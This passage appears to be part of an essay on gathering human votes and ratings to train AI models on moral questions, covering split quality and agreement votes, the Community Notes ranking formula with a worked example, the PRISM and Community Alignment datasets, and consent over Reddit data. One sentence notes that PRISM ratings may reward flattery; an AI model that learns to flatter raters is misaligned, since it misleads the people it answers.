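An upvote can mean that a reader finds a comment well argued or that the reader agrees with it. If the forum collected separate votes for quality and agreement, readers of the thread about the father could mark the comment about duty as well argued and still disagree with it. A developer could then train a model on the quality votes without also training it on the forum's moral opinion.

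Voting on agreement separately takes an extra click, which many voters will skip, so the agreement count may come from fewer and more opinionated people. Readers may also rate a comment's quality higher because they agree with it. LessWrong gives established members more powerful votes, so its totals don't count everyone equally. There seems to be no published test of a reward model trained on quality and agreement votes separately, so the benefit for moral questions is plausible but unmeasured.

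### Ranking across divided groups

Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on the social network X, tackles one-sided crowds. Contributors rate proposed notes, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core of the published algorithm predicts each rating as

$$\text{rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is in general. The product $f_u f_n$ captures how well the note's slant fits the rater's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. What remains is $i_n$, the note's appeal across viewpoints, and a note needs a high value of $i_n$ to appear.

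Suppose a forum has 80 members on one side of a moral divide and 20 on the other. Answer A pleases 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one, while answer B pleases 65% of each. A wins a simple count by 74 approvals to 65. The formula would attribute A's lopsided support to its slant and score its appeal at 50%, so B would win with 65%.

The method needs each person's voting history, which SHP doesn't contain, so *Cura*'s public voting records would be a better starting point. The method also leaves many cases undecided, since most proposed notes never win enough support from both sides to appear. That could be useful for moral training data, because a developer could see which questions divide people.

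A more serious problem is that agreement across groups isn't the same as being right. In a society split between slaveholders and abolitionists, this ranking would have ranked the case for abolition low and promoted something milder. Researchers have found that people share misleading posts less once a note appears. That is encouraging, but it is evidence about factual corrections, and nobody seems to have shown that the ranking selects better moral answers.

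### Recording who is judging

PRISM addresses the anonymity of votes by linking each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, including age, religion, country and a short statement of values. The participants were born in 75 countries, and the samples from Britain and the United States roughly match each country's census. About 61% of the conversations began with a request to discuss something controversial or connected to the participant's values, so PRISM contains far more moral material than most preference data.

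Participants rated answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and saw nobody else's ratings. Hiding the ratings removes herding, and the scale records how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. A developer can also check whether an answer is popular with everyone or only with one group.

Besides the expense, the main drawback is limited scale. The participants all spoke English, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Each person wrote their own prompts, so usually only one person judged a given set of answers. PRISM therefore can't show how people split over the son's case, whereas a forum with separate vote counts could. The raters were also the people asking, so their ratings may reward flattery in a way that bystanders' votes don't.

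Kirk and colleagues found that what participants said they wanted from a chatbot before the conversations correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. This is a reason to be wary of inferring people's values from their choices. Participants also disagreed about whether a chatbot should reflect their values at all. On average, they rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100, compared with 86 to 89 for qualities such as being factual and helpful.

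Community Alignment offers people responses that reflect different values, because people can't choose a view that none of the responses expresses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, shows through analysis and experiments that standard ways of collecting preferences can't teach a model certain preferences. Offering a wider range of responses costs money, and it makes the designers responsible for deciding which values to include. It can also lead them to mistake annoyance at an irrelevant response for a value judgment, as the low ratings for advice about sustainability suggested. The paper treats being able to represent varied preferences as an intermediate step, and doesn't recommend that a model follow all of them.

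### Consent and access

PRISM's participants gave informed consent, whereas Reddit's users voted to sort comments, and most had no idea that their votes might train a model. Stanford collected SHP through Reddit's public data interface, without a separate agreement with the company. Reddit began charging for large-scale access in 2023 and signed licensing deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. In 2025 it sued Anthropic and Perplexity for allegedly taking its content without permission. A developer who wants new large-scale vote data now needs a licence or risks a lawsuit. But the licence fee goes to Reddit, and the voters still have no say. Someone who regrets an upvote can't withdraw it from a dataset that researchers have already downloaded.
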